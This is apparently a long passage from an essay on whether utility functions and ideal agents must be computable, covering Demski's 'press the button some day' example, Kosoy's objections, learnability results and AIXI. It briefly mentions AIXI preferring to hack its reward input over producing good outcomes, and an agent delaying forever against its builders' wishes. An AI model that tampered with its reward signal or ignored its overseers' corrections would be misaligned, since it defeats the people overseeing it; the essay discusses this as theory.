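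The definition of a computable preference matters here because of Bridges and Richman's (1991) *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem on the existence of a utility function*. Debreu's theorem is the standard result that continuous preferences over goods have a utility function, and "recursive" is an older word for computable.

Even when the utility function is computable, there may be no computable bundle that maximizes it within the budget, and Richter and Wong cite known examples. They prove that this can't happen under an assumption economists often make, that any blend of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. In *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium*, Wong and Richter (1999) construct an economy whose components are all computable but which has no computable competitive equilibrium.

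Richter and Wong also describe a consumer who makes computable choices but has no computable utility function. The example comes from Hurwicz and Richter's 1971 work. A program can calculate everything the consumer buys at different prices and incomes, and these purchases never form a cycle like the fruit trader's. They reveal that the consumer prefers bundle x to bundle y, and prefers y to each of an endless series of bundles that get closer and closer to x. Any utility function that fits these choices must jump at x, so it can't be computable, because computable functions are continuous.

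This example goes further than the earlier agent, which cared about its long-run average reward. That agent's behaviour also maximised a computable utility function, but no computable utility function generates this consumer's purchases. This doesn't contradict the positive theorems, which assume that a program can list the agent's preferences. A program can calculate what someone buys without being able to list a full set of preferences that would explain it.

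### A gambler with an uncomputable utility

Within the conditions of Lopez-Wild's theorem, a gambler can lack a computable utility function only if no program can list the gambler's preferences. Such a gambler needs no more than three outcomes. Let the best have utility 1, the worst 0, and the middle one

h = the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every n for which program n halts

A program can list the mixtures worse than the middle outcome. It runs all programs side by side, adds 1/2ⁿ to a running total whenever program n halts, and lists every mixture whose chance of the best outcome is below the current total. But no program can list the mixtures better than the middle outcome. If one could, the two searches together would give h, the limit of the running total, to any precision, and the binary digits of h reveal which programs halt.

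Tyler's claim allows for exceptions among uncomputable agents, but this gambler obeys all four axioms and maximises expected utility, even though no program can calculate its utilities.

The example also depends on the gambler responding correctly to ever finer odds. If all the odds were whole percentages, there would be 101 mixtures to compare with the middle outcome, and a short table would reproduce every choice. A longer table would do the same for odds quoted to ten decimal places. Because a table can reproduce any finite record of the gambler's choices, no such record could show that they were uncomputable.

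## A button that must be pressed some day

The last gambler's utility was uncomputable because it encoded which programs halt. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gives a simpler example in his 2020 post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. An agent can press a button on any day. It gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Waiting one more day doesn't lower its utility, since it can still press tomorrow, but if it waits forever it gets 20 less than if it had pressed.

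Demski was arguing against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a utility function takes a complete description of the physical world and returns a number, and some program can compute that number. He later said that the post was inspired by another alignment researcher's remark, roughly that it's hard to see what an uncomputable utility function would mean for a person unless the brain is uncomputable. Tyler's claim similarly treats uncomputability as something that could only come from a very exotic agent. But the agent with the button isn't exotic, and it could achieve its goal on the first morning.

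### Scoring an endless history

We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A scoring program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then print 10. If the agent never presses the button, the program reads zeros forever and prints nothing. If we make it stop after a million zeros and print −10, it is off by 20 for the history in which the agent presses the button the next day. Any other number it printed at that point could also be off by at least 10, because no number is less than 10 away from both possible utilities, 10 and −10.

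Adding the agent's source code to the description doesn't help in general, because determining whether a program will ever press a button is as hard as determining whether it will ever halt.

Computable utility functions on histories have to be continuous, and this one isn't. A history with a press on day t agrees with the history of no press for the first t − 1 days. As t grows, a continuous utility function would have to give the two histories ever closer values, but here the values stay at 10 and −10.

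Frank_R's first proposed counterexample to this rule used histories made of 0s, 1s and 2s. If a history contains no 2, its utility is a weighted sum of its entries, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If it contains a 2, its utility is 3/4. This function jumps, but it doesn't refute the rule, because no program can compute it. A program that has read only zeros can't rule out a later 2, however many zeros it has read, so it can't distinguish a utility of 0 from one of 3/4.

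Continuity is a strict requirement for goals that an agent either meets or doesn't. According to the blog Mathematics and Computation (2006), a function from endless sequences to 0 or 1 is continuous if its value depends on only finitely many entries. The goal "press the button within ten days" meets this condition, but "press the button some day" does not.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) also gives a procedure for calculating how many entries are enough, for histories with finitely many possible entries at each step. The procedure runs the scoring program on every string of length 1, then every string of length 2, and so on. It stops at the first length, H, at which the scoring program needs no entry past the end of any string. The first H steps then determine the utility of every history to within the chosen margin.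 For the program that looks for a 1, the procedure would never stop, because that program always needs an entry past the end of a string of zeros.

### Acting on a goal that no program can score

To act on this goal, an agent doesn't need to score a whole history. It only needs a probability that the press will ever happen, which it can update each day. Demski sketches an agent of this kind. To put numbers on it, suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that the press comes on day 1, 1/8 for day 2, 1/16 for day 3 and, in general, 2^−(t+1) for day t. These add up to 1/2, which leaves 1/2 for no press at all. The expected utility at the start is

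0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

After n days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 2^−(n+1), while "never" still has 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a later press is

2^−(n+1) / (2^−(n+1) + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

| Days without a press | Chance of a later press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

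A pocket calculator is enough to compute this table and find the right action. Pressing today gives 10 for certain and waiting always gives less in expectation, so the agent presses on day 1.

The expected utilities in the table approach −10, the correct utility of a history with no press. In a history with a press, the expected utility jumps to 10 on the day of the press and stays there. So the agent's estimates converge on the true utility in every history, but no estimate made before a press is guaranteed to be close to it. On day 10, for example, the agent's estimate is −9.98, but a press on day 11 would make the true utility 10.

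A commenter on the post argued that people often pursue goals they can't evaluate. A general can't calculate the chance of winning a war from everything he knows, but he can still judge that one action improves the chance more than another. Demski partly resisted this defence of his own position. Programs such as AlphaGo also use quick estimates of how good a position is, but they learn those estimates from feedback, and the feedback requires a program that can score finished games. So one could still think that utilities have to be computable somewhere. An agent can get feedback after it presses the button, but there is no day on which it could learn that it will never press.

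### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

Demski's calculation fits a version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, and Ethan Bolker, a mathematician, developed in the 1960s. In the reductive picture, we start with a utility for each complete world and then average over worlds to get expected utilities. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, the agent assigns both a probability and a value directly to propositions, such as "I press the button some day". The values must obey an averaging rule. If A and B can't both be true, then

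V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

For example, "no press on day 1" is true if the button is pressed later, which has probability 1/4 and value 10, or if it is never pressed, which has probability 1/2 and value −10. The rule gives (2.5 − 5)/0.75, or about −3.3, which matches the table. The agent gets this value without computing the utility of any endless history.

In this framework, a world would be a proposition detailed enough to settle every question. The framework doesn't require such propositions to exist, and its standard axioms assume that one can always add more detail. Demski finds this a more realistic picture of people. He doubts that people have a utility function even approximately, but finds it easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

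The framework also relaxes countable additivity, the usual rule that the probability of a press some day must equal the sum of the probabilities for day 1, day 2 and so on. Demski argued in the discussion that no agent can enforce this rule by checking finitely many of its beliefs. Without it, an agent may give every particular day a probability of 0 and still give "some day" a probability of 1/2.

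Lopez-Wild draws the opposite conclusion. He proves that no finitely additive measure is computable, and argues that agents with limited resources therefore can't have such beliefs, so countable additivity is the right norm for them. The two positions may not conflict. A program can easily store the odd beliefs about the button, since they consist of a 0 for each day and a single 1/2. Lopez-Wild's theorem is about measures over a much larger collection of events, and it isn't clear that an agent who works with a list of sentences needs such a measure.

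Demski prefers to go further and use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements, including mathematical ones, before anyone has proved or refuted them. An agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with a series of bets. Demski proposes to drop the utility function and treat utility as an uncertain quantity about which the agent has expectations.

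In the simple example, an agent of this kind presses at once if it has any doubt that it will press later. But Demski concedes that it may put off pressing forever if waiting has some real benefit. Suppose pressing on day t has utility 10 − 1/t, so that later presses are slightly better, and never pressing still has utility −10. Pressing on day 10 has utility 9.9. Waiting is better if the agent is more than about 99.95 per cent sure that it will press eventually, since any later press has utility of at least 9.909. The agent might be confident enough to wait every day, and so never press. No observation would refute its belief that it will press eventually, because infinitely many days always remain.

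Logical induction doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about uncomputable matters, such as whether a program halts. Demski compares the agent's belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. Such numbers can be added to arithmetic without contradiction, and the agent can likewise consistently believe that the button will be pressed on a day that comes after every day it will ever see. Demski accepts that the people who built such a system might object strongly to its behaviour, and he leaves open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

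### Kosoy's objections and Demski's replies

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, objected to the post in its comments and again in a later review. She agrees with one of its motives, that an agent shouldn't need to know fundamental physics before it can care about anything, so its utility function shouldn't need a list of particles as input. But she thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework gives only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how the agent revises the values it assigns them after an observation. She also thinks the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions. They can take descriptions in whatever terms the agent cares about, such as people or paperclips, while the agent learns the microscopic details separately.

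Kosoy doubts that anyone needs goals like the button. She calls discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated", and would rather understand the computable case thoroughly before generalising. Demski replied that he wanted to cover every preference a coherent agent could have, because otherwise he might exclude some human ones. Some human values might never have a final definition, because people can keep doing philosophical work on them forever. When he suggested a preference for beauty that exists whether or not anyone observes it, Kosoy said she couldn't make sense of it and asked for a simpler example.

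Ordinary wishes sometimes have the same form as the button. Someone may want a cure for a disease to arrive some day, or want a language never to die out. No one could confirm from any finite stretch of history that the cure will never arrive or that the language will never die out. It's hard to know whether people mean such wishes to apply literally over endless time. Someone who wants a cure some day probably wants it much more in this century than in a million years, and a utility function that reflects this could be computable.

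Kosoy's next objection is that an agent with a discontinuous utility function may have no best policy. For example, if pressing the button on day t pays 10 − 1/t, a press pays 9 on day 1, 9.5 on day 2 and 9.99 on day 100. Pressing a day later is always better, but never pressing is worst of all. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because the expected payment is still below 10 and some fixed day pays more. If the utility function were continuous, never pressing would have to pay 10, the limit of the other payments, and would therefore be the best policy.

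An agent with a discontinuous utility function can still have an optimal policy. In the original example, every policy that is certain to press eventually is optimal. If an agent gets 1 for never pressing and 0 for pressing, its best policy is never to press, although no program can compute its utilities. An agent can lack an optimal policy when the utilities of longer and longer delays approach a value that endless delay doesn't give.

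Demski suggested accepting a bounded loss when there is no best policy, though he expected this to be harder to work out for utilities than for beliefs. With the payment of 10 − 1/t, an agent willing to lose 0.01 can press on day 100. But somebody has to choose how much loss to accept, and that choice amounts to setting a deadline. An agent with the computable goal "press on day 100" would act the same way.

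Demski argued that there is no foolproof way to detect agents that delay forever, so people have to rely on their own judgement. If someone looks at a machine and concludes that it should press the button now, the machine isn't doing what that person wants, and a good method of learning human values should take that objection into account.

Kosoy's last objection is to the claim that an agent can compute its expectations even when it can't compute its utilities. In the table above it can, but only because the probabilities were convenient. In her example, someone picks a program at random by flipping coins, and a press happens on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite series of days by running all the short programs for long enough. But the probability that there is ever a press is the probability that a random program halts,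 which is Chaitin's constant, Ω, and no program can compute it. The expected utility at the start is 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too.

As with the last gambler's middle outcome, a program could confirm that this expected utility is above a given value but not, in general, that it is below a given value. This doesn't matter to an agent that can press the button itself, because pressing today still gives 10. The problem arises when the agent has to choose between giving something up to guarantee that the button is pressed and leaving it to the random program.

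Demski claims that the Jeffrey-Bolker framework covers more computable agents than the standard one, but concedes that he hasn't shown this in detail. A computable utility function with computable probabilities gives computable values for propositions, but computable values don't guarantee a computable utility function. The agent in the table is an example, since its values are computable and its utility function isn't. Kosoy's example shows that an agent with such a goal also needs suitable beliefs, and nobody in the exchange established how common such beliefs are.

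In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy lists reliance on expected utility as a "nonproblem". She treats the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as evidence for the model, but gives more weight to the successful theories built on expected utility, such as control theory and game theory. She thinks critics should offer either a demonstrably better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. The button doesn't meet this standard, because an expected utility maximiser handles the original version easily.

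### Which goals a machine can learn

Some results in reinforcement learning support Kosoy's preference for continuous utilities. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to get a high score, which is usually a sum of rewards, either up to a fixed step or with later rewards discounted. Some researchers have also tried goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". "Eventually press the button" is one of its simplest formulas.

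Yang and colleagues study when a learner can be confident of doing well. They call a goal PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if an algorithm can find a policy within any chosen margin of the best one, with any chosen probability short of certainty. The algorithm must do this within a number of trials set in advance. That number may depend on the margin, the probability and the size of the environment, but not on how the environment works, because the learner doesn't know that yet.

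In 2022 the same researchers proved that the only learnable goals in linear temporal logic are the finitary ones, which are always either achieved or failed within a fixed number of steps. "Eventually press" isn't one of them. For example, a learner might face two rooms, each with a locked button. In one room the lock has a tiny chance of opening each day, and in the other it never opens. The learner can explore both rooms during training, but must then choose one and stay there. If it chooses the room whose lock can open, it is certain to reach the button eventually, however small the daily chance.

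Suppose the learner has N days of training and the daily chance is 1/(1000N). It will almost certainly never see a lock open, so it has to guess which room is right. However it guesses, its chance of success is at most about a half in at least one of the two possible arrangements, even though the best policy would be certain to succeed. More training doesn't solve the problem, because for any N some environments have an even smaller daily chance. If the goal discounted later presses, a wrong guess would hardly matter, because a press thousands of days away would be worth almost nothing.

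The 2023 paper proves that every computable goal is learnable, and the proof turns the goal into a more familiar one:

1. Calculate the number of steps H after which the rest of the history can hardly affect the score.
2. Replace the score of each history with the score of a history that has the same first H steps and then repeats one fixed state and action forever.
3. Treat each possible history of up to H steps as a state in its own right, and give a reward only at step H.
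4. Run an existing algorithm for problems that end after H steps.

The number of trials is finite but may be enormous, because the definition doesn't require learning to be efficient. A goal can also be learnable without being computable. Yang and colleagues describe a goal that gives 0 to a single endless sequence, in which the runs of one symbol keep getting longer, and 1 to everything else. This goal is discontinuous and therefore uncomputable, but in an environment with finitely many states that sequence has probability 0, so all policies are equally good and there is nothing to learn. They know of no goal of this kind in earlier work, and conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, of the learnable goals that researchers have proposed.

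They also show that some substitutes for "eventually" are learnable. One, from 2017, has a fixed chance of expiring at each step, and the press counts only if it comes before the expiry. With a chance of 1 per cent a day, a press on day t is worth 0.99^(t−1). A press on day 70 is worth about half as much as one on day 1, and a press on day 1,000 is worth about 0.00004. A machine can learn this goal, but it has almost no reason to prefer a press in three years' time to no press at all. Lowering the chance of expiry brings the substitute closer to the original, but they are the same only if the chance is zero, and then the goal is no longer learnable.

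### A computable agent with an uncomputable goal

An agent that presses on day 1 achieves Demski's goal, but it also achieves the computable goal "press on day 1", so we can't tell from this behaviour which goal it has. A choice between gambles can distinguish the two goals. Suppose the agent can choose between a guaranteed press on day N and a coin toss between a press on day 1 and no press ever. With Demski's utilities, the guarantee is worth 10 and the coin toss is worth 0, so the agent takes the guarantee however large N is.

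An agent whose utility is a computable function of the history can't do this if it prefers a press on day 1 to none. As N grows, the utility of a press on day N has to approach the utility of no press, so the coin toss must be better beyond some N. With the discount of 1 per cent a day, the agent switches to the coin toss when N reaches 70.

Yet a very short program can always take the guarantee. It picks whichever option makes a press more likely, regardless of when the press would happen. Its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. This doesn't contradict Lopez-Wild's theorem, which requires preferences over histories to be continuous, because these are discontinuous at the history in which the button is never pressed.

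One commenter objected that the whole difficulty came from a bad choice of outcomes. If only the button matters, the list needs just two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed", and a program can easily assign them 10 and −10. Demski answered that an agent never observes either outcome as such, because it sees only whether a press has happened on a given day. He added a version in which each day also brings good or bad events. The agent cares about these too, though never as much as about the press, so two outcomes are no longer enough.

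Both are right about the case they describe. The short program can handle "never" because it reads it as a word in the offer, whereas a program that had to recognise "never" in an endless string of zeros would run forever. So a finite agent can be computable even if its goal is uncomputable, as long as it works with statements about the endless future instead of the endless future itself. An observer who sees only a finite number of its choices could explain them with a computable goal and a very slow discount, but someone who read the program would see that it ignores the date.

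## AIXI, an uncomputable agent that maximises expected utility

AIXI has a simple goal, but no program can reproduce its behaviour. This reverses the case of the agent with the button, which had an uncomputable goal that a short program could pursue. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. After each action AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and its utility function is the total reward. It has to learn everything else from experience, and it initially gives some probability to every environment that a program could produce.

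### The decision rule

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. At step k of a life of m steps, AIXI takes the action that achieves the first maximum in

max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w

The maxima run over AIXI's remaining actions, and the sums run over the observations and rewards that might follow each one. The bracket contains the utility, which is the total reward still to come. The last factor, w, is the weight of a possible history:

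w = the sum of 2^−ℓ(q) over every program q that produces exactly this history's observations and rewards when given its actions

Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The universal prior gives a 10-bit program 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI learns by dropping every program whose output differs from what it has seen. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. Program lengths depend on the universal machine that runs the programs (in effect, the programming language), and Hutter's definition allows any reasonable choice.

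Suppose AIXI has ruled out all but two programs and has two steps left. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right, and a 5-bit program does the opposite. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The first pull reveals which program is correct, so AIXI can get a reward of 1 on the second pull in either case.

Value(left first) = 0.8 × (1 + 1) + 0.2 × (0 + 1) = 1.8

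Value(right first) = 0.2 × (1 + 1) + 0.8 × (0 + 1) = 1.2

AIXI pulls left. If it had to commit to both pulls in advance, its best plan would be to pull left twice, which is worth only 1.6. The rule alternates between maxima and sums to include the extra 0.2 that comes from seeing the first reward before choosing again.

Other versions of AIXI run forever and discount later rewards. In both cases, the total reward is bounded if each individual reward is bounded. This bound avoids the undefined expected utilities that de Blanc derived for unbounded utility functions.

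### Why no program can be AIXI

AIXI's uncomputability doesn't come from its rewards. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that if the agent knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops, a program can find an action as close to optimal as desired. If successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, looking ten steps ahead is enough to bring the error below 0.001. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, that means checking about a million sequences.

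AIXI is uncomputable because of its prior. To find the probability of the next observation, AIXI needs the total weight of the programs that will output it. We can run all programs side by side and add up the weight of those that have produced the observation. But some programs match everything so far and then run for a very long time without printing anything more. As with the gambler's utility h, we can't in general tell how much weight is still to be added.

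An agent can sometimes find the best action without exact probabilities, so this doesn't yet prove that AIXI's behaviour is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter prove that by contradiction. Suppose some program reproduced AIXI's behaviour. We could then write an environment that runs the program and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, but a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some weight, say one in a billion.

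Since AIXI acts like the program, it receives 0 at every step. AIXI provably learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so the value it expects from continuing to act like the program falls towards 0, and eventually below one in a billion. But deviating has an expected value of at least one in a billion (on a scale where the highest possible value is 1), because the environment that would reward it is consistent with everything AIXI has seen. The best action is therefore to deviate, so the program doesn't reproduce AIXI.

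The proof works for every universal machine, but it needs a qualification for agents with a finite life. An AIXI that lives for exactly a million steps meets only finitely many situations, so a table could reproduce its behaviour. But no program can return the right table for every lifetime m it is given.

### Guesses that settle

A problem is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if there is no sign of when it has settled. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, is an example. A second program can print "never stops", run the first, and print "stops" if it does. The guess changes at most once, but a reader who sees "never stops" can't tell whether it is final. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because ordinary computers can't approach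 anything harder even in this weak sense.

The table gives their upper limits for several agents. "One level higher" means that the program's guesses would settle if it could also consult a device that solves the halting problem, and "two levels higher" means that it would need an even stronger device.

| Agent | Exactly the best action | An action within a small error of the best |
|---|---|---|
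| Knows its computable, never-ending environment | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI with a finite life | one level higher | limit computable |
| AIXI with an endless life, original definition | two levels higher | one level higher |
| AIXI with an endless life, revised definition | one level higher | limit computable |

Accepting a small error helps when two actions are equally good. A program's estimates for them may keep swapping order, so its recommendation never settles. The program can avoid this by switching only when another action looks better by some fixed margin. The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so that the agent's loss tends to zero. Hutter's overview calls the actions of the finite-lived AIXI limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter show this only for nearly best actions.

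The revised definition avoids two other problems by counting every reward that the agent receives. The original counts rewards only in histories that continue forever, but some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further rewards. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action, because the reward of 1 isn't counted. The original definition is also harder to compute, since checking that a program will always produce another observation means checking infinitely many steps. For some universal machines and some margins of error, the original version isn't limit computable even approximately.

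### From rewards to other utilities

An agent that maximises a reward signal has a reason to tamper with the signal. Alex Mennen pointed out in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* that AIXI would rather hack its input channel than make good things happen. A forum writer called Anja had already proposed, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function that gives a value to every possible future history. Laurent Orseau designed agents of this general kind that seek knowledge instead of reward.

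Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function on histories. A discontinuous utility function may have no best policy, and their example is much the same as the button that is worth slightly more for each day's delay. So AIXI can have many goals besides reward, but the theorem doesn't cover the goal "press the button some day".

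The utility function doesn't have to be computable. Wyeth and Hutter's main computability result assumes only that it is continuous and that a program can approach its values from below. The earlier weighted sum that counts the reward at step n only if program n halts meets both conditions, because a program can add each reward to the total once the corresponding program halts. An agent with this utility function would have uncomputable behaviour and uncomputable utilities, and would still maximise expected utility.

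### Beliefs in which the history can end

Because some programs stop producing output, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. No program can remove them from the list, because doing so would require predicting which programs will keep producing output. Someone who gives AIXI a general utility function has to decide what the missing probability means.

The missing probability could be the chance that the history ends, which many writers on AIXI describe as death. The utility function must then give values to finite histories too. The missing probability could instead represent ignorance, because some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The agent then considers every way of dividing it among possible continuations, and Wyeth and Hutter evaluate each policy by the division that gives the lowest average utility. This worst-case average is called a Choquet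 integral.

In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a one-half chance that no further observation or reward arrives. Later rewards count for less, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Choosing action 1 forever is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, choosing action 2 forever is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

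so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step, because 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards. This adds another 2/3, making action 2 worth 4/3, so the agent now prefers it. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would pay nothing, and both interpretations would give 2/3.

The difference is starker for negative rewards. If every step gives a reward of −1, living forever totals −1 and ending at once totals 0, so an agent that equates missing probability with death gets the most utility by ending its history. Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied such suicidal agents in 2016. Under the worst-case rule, an early end also counts as −1, which removes this incentive.

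The worst-case values are also easier to compute. As a program runs the hypotheses for longer, it finds more futures in which observations continue. Each one replaces a worst case with something at least as good, so the estimated value can only rise towards the true value. With negative rewards and the death interpretation, finding such a future may add losses and lower the estimate, and in general no program can approach the true value from below. The advantage of using worst-case values is limited because nearly optimal versions of AIXI were already limit computable without them.

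Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, but they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. They show that judging by the worst case can still count as maximising expected utility, even though the agent no longer seems to average over a single probability distribution. If we add histories that stop to the list of outcomes and give each one the utility of its worst continuation, the worst-case values become ordinary expected utilities. As with the fruit trader, whether the agent maximises expected utility depends on what we list as outcomes.

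### Computable approximations

The simplest way to approximate AIXI is to store its early actions in a table. Suppose rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4 and so on. An agent whose table gives AIXI's action in every situation that can arise in the first ten steps gets within 1/1024 of AIXI's expected score, whatever it does afterwards. Computable agents can therefore come as close to AIXI's expected score as one likes, but nobody has a general method for filling in the table.

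Hutter's scaled-down version, AIXItl, is computable because it limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but it is still far too slow to use. Joel Veness and colleagues described a practical agent in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). Their agent samples possible futures rather than examining all of them, and spends more time on the promising ones. It replaces the set of all programs with a mixture of prediction suffix trees, which predict the next observation from the most recent actions and observations. It learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules.

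The restriction to suffix trees loses much of AIXI's generality, although the paper claims that this approach largely preserves it. Suppose a light flashes at every prime-numbered step. A short program produces this pattern, so AIXI would soon learn it. A tree that uses only a fixed number of recent steps can't, because some gaps between primes are longer than that number, and the recent steps then look the same whether or not a flash is due.

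*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that predicts its total reward over a fixed number of coming steps, rather than each observation. It predicts this total rounded down to one of M levels, which introduces an error of less than 1/M. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence and uncomputability as the main obstacle. According to the paper, brute-force approximations improve with more computing power, but steady gains require very rapidly growing amounts of it.

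### A prior for every behaviour

Calling AIXI the most intelligent agent assumes that its prior is sensible. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this assumption can fail badly. For any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever, there is a prior that gives most of its weight to an environment where any other action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. As long as the agent follows the policy, it observes exactly what it would in an ordinary environment, so it never gets evidence against the one with hell.

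In their construction, the hell hypothesis has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number we choose. If ε is 0.01, the ordinary hypotheses have a combined probability of about 0.0099. Deviating from the policy can't be worth more than that, even if it would bring the highest possible reward under all of them. AIXI therefore obeys the policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. With the wrong prior, AIXI can get only a third of the digits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

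For agents with a finite life, they prove the stronger result that any policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, at least in the situations that the policy leads to. With a suitable prior, AIXI could spend its whole life acting like a thermostat. Dewey's construction reproduced any agent by choosing the utility function, whereas this one keeps the utility fixed as total reward and chooses the beliefs. So even if we know that an agent maximises reward under a universal prior, we can't predict what it will do without knowing the prior.

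One reply is that these priors are contrived, because they come from universal machines that nobody would naturally choose. We could rule them out by requiring that the machine and some standard reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter mention this remedy, but point out that somebody then has to choose the reference machine. They also cite Markus Müller's failed attempt to define a natural machine mathematically.

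Another reply is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. With the numbers above, the agent would ignore the threat of hell after about one pick in a hundred. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes an exploring agent that is limit computable. But such agents sometimes take actions that they expect to greatly reduce their utility, so they no longer maximise expected utility by their own beliefs.

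Cole Wyeth, in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, does not see this as a defect. He thinks a prior always contains some knowledge, and that an agent is right to avoid exploring when it judges the risk too great. People can also correct a bad prior by giving the agent a record of what happened when someone else deviated. That would work against the hell hypothesis, since a single harmless deviation refutes it. But this method requires someone who already knows which mistake to correct, and relying on it means giving up the idea that AIXI is the best agent regardless of its prior.

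All sides accept that AIXI maximises expected utility given its beliefs, and the dispute is about whether those beliefs are good. It also maximises expected utility in the axiomatic sense if the outcomes are histories, including those that end. So even if someone could build a machine that no program can imitate, it would be an exception to the utility model only if its preferences broke the axioms.

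## A physical machine that exceeds any program

No program can be AIXI, so nobody can build it exactly from ordinary computers. But some other physical process might do what programs can't. Tyler dismissed this possibility by appealing to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a conjecture about physics. The principle is easy to confuse with the Church-Turing thesis, an older and much more secure claim about mathematics.

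The original Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines an "effective" method as a finite list of exact instructions that someone could carry out with pencil and paper, without insight, in a finite number of steps. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed, in different terms, that Turing machines can carry out every such method. This does not imply that rote calculation could reproduce everything a star or a brain can do.

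In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch stated a version of the physical claim, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that finite means can realise. He pointed out that this is false if the computer is a Turing machine and the system obeys classical physics, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine is discrete. He proposed a universal quantum computer instead. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir later stated a weaker version, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the truth of this version as an open question.

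In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy gave the best known argument for part of the claim that a program can calculate the behaviour of any physical machine. He considered deterministic machines that work in discrete steps, and assumed a minimum size for their parts and a maximum speed for signals. What a part does next then depends only on its immediate surroundings, which can be arranged in a limited number of ways, and Gandy proved that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of the whole. His proof doesn't cover continuous systems such as waves. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying the standard wave equation can start in a computable state and later reach an uncomputable one. Nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible.

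People often argue that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, because a brain is a finite physical system that obeys physical laws. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects this inference.

### How much a finite object can hold

Participants in the LessWrong exchanges took it for granted that brains are finite. Physics offers some support for this in the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. It limits the entropy of any object of a given size and energy. *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) gives the formula with all its constants, and in bits it becomes

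I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is its total energy including its mass, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A brain of 1.5 kilograms in a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres has an energy of about 1.35 × 10¹⁷ joules, so

I ≤ (2π × 0.067 × 1.35 × 10¹⁷) / (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ × 3 × 10⁸ × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁴² bits

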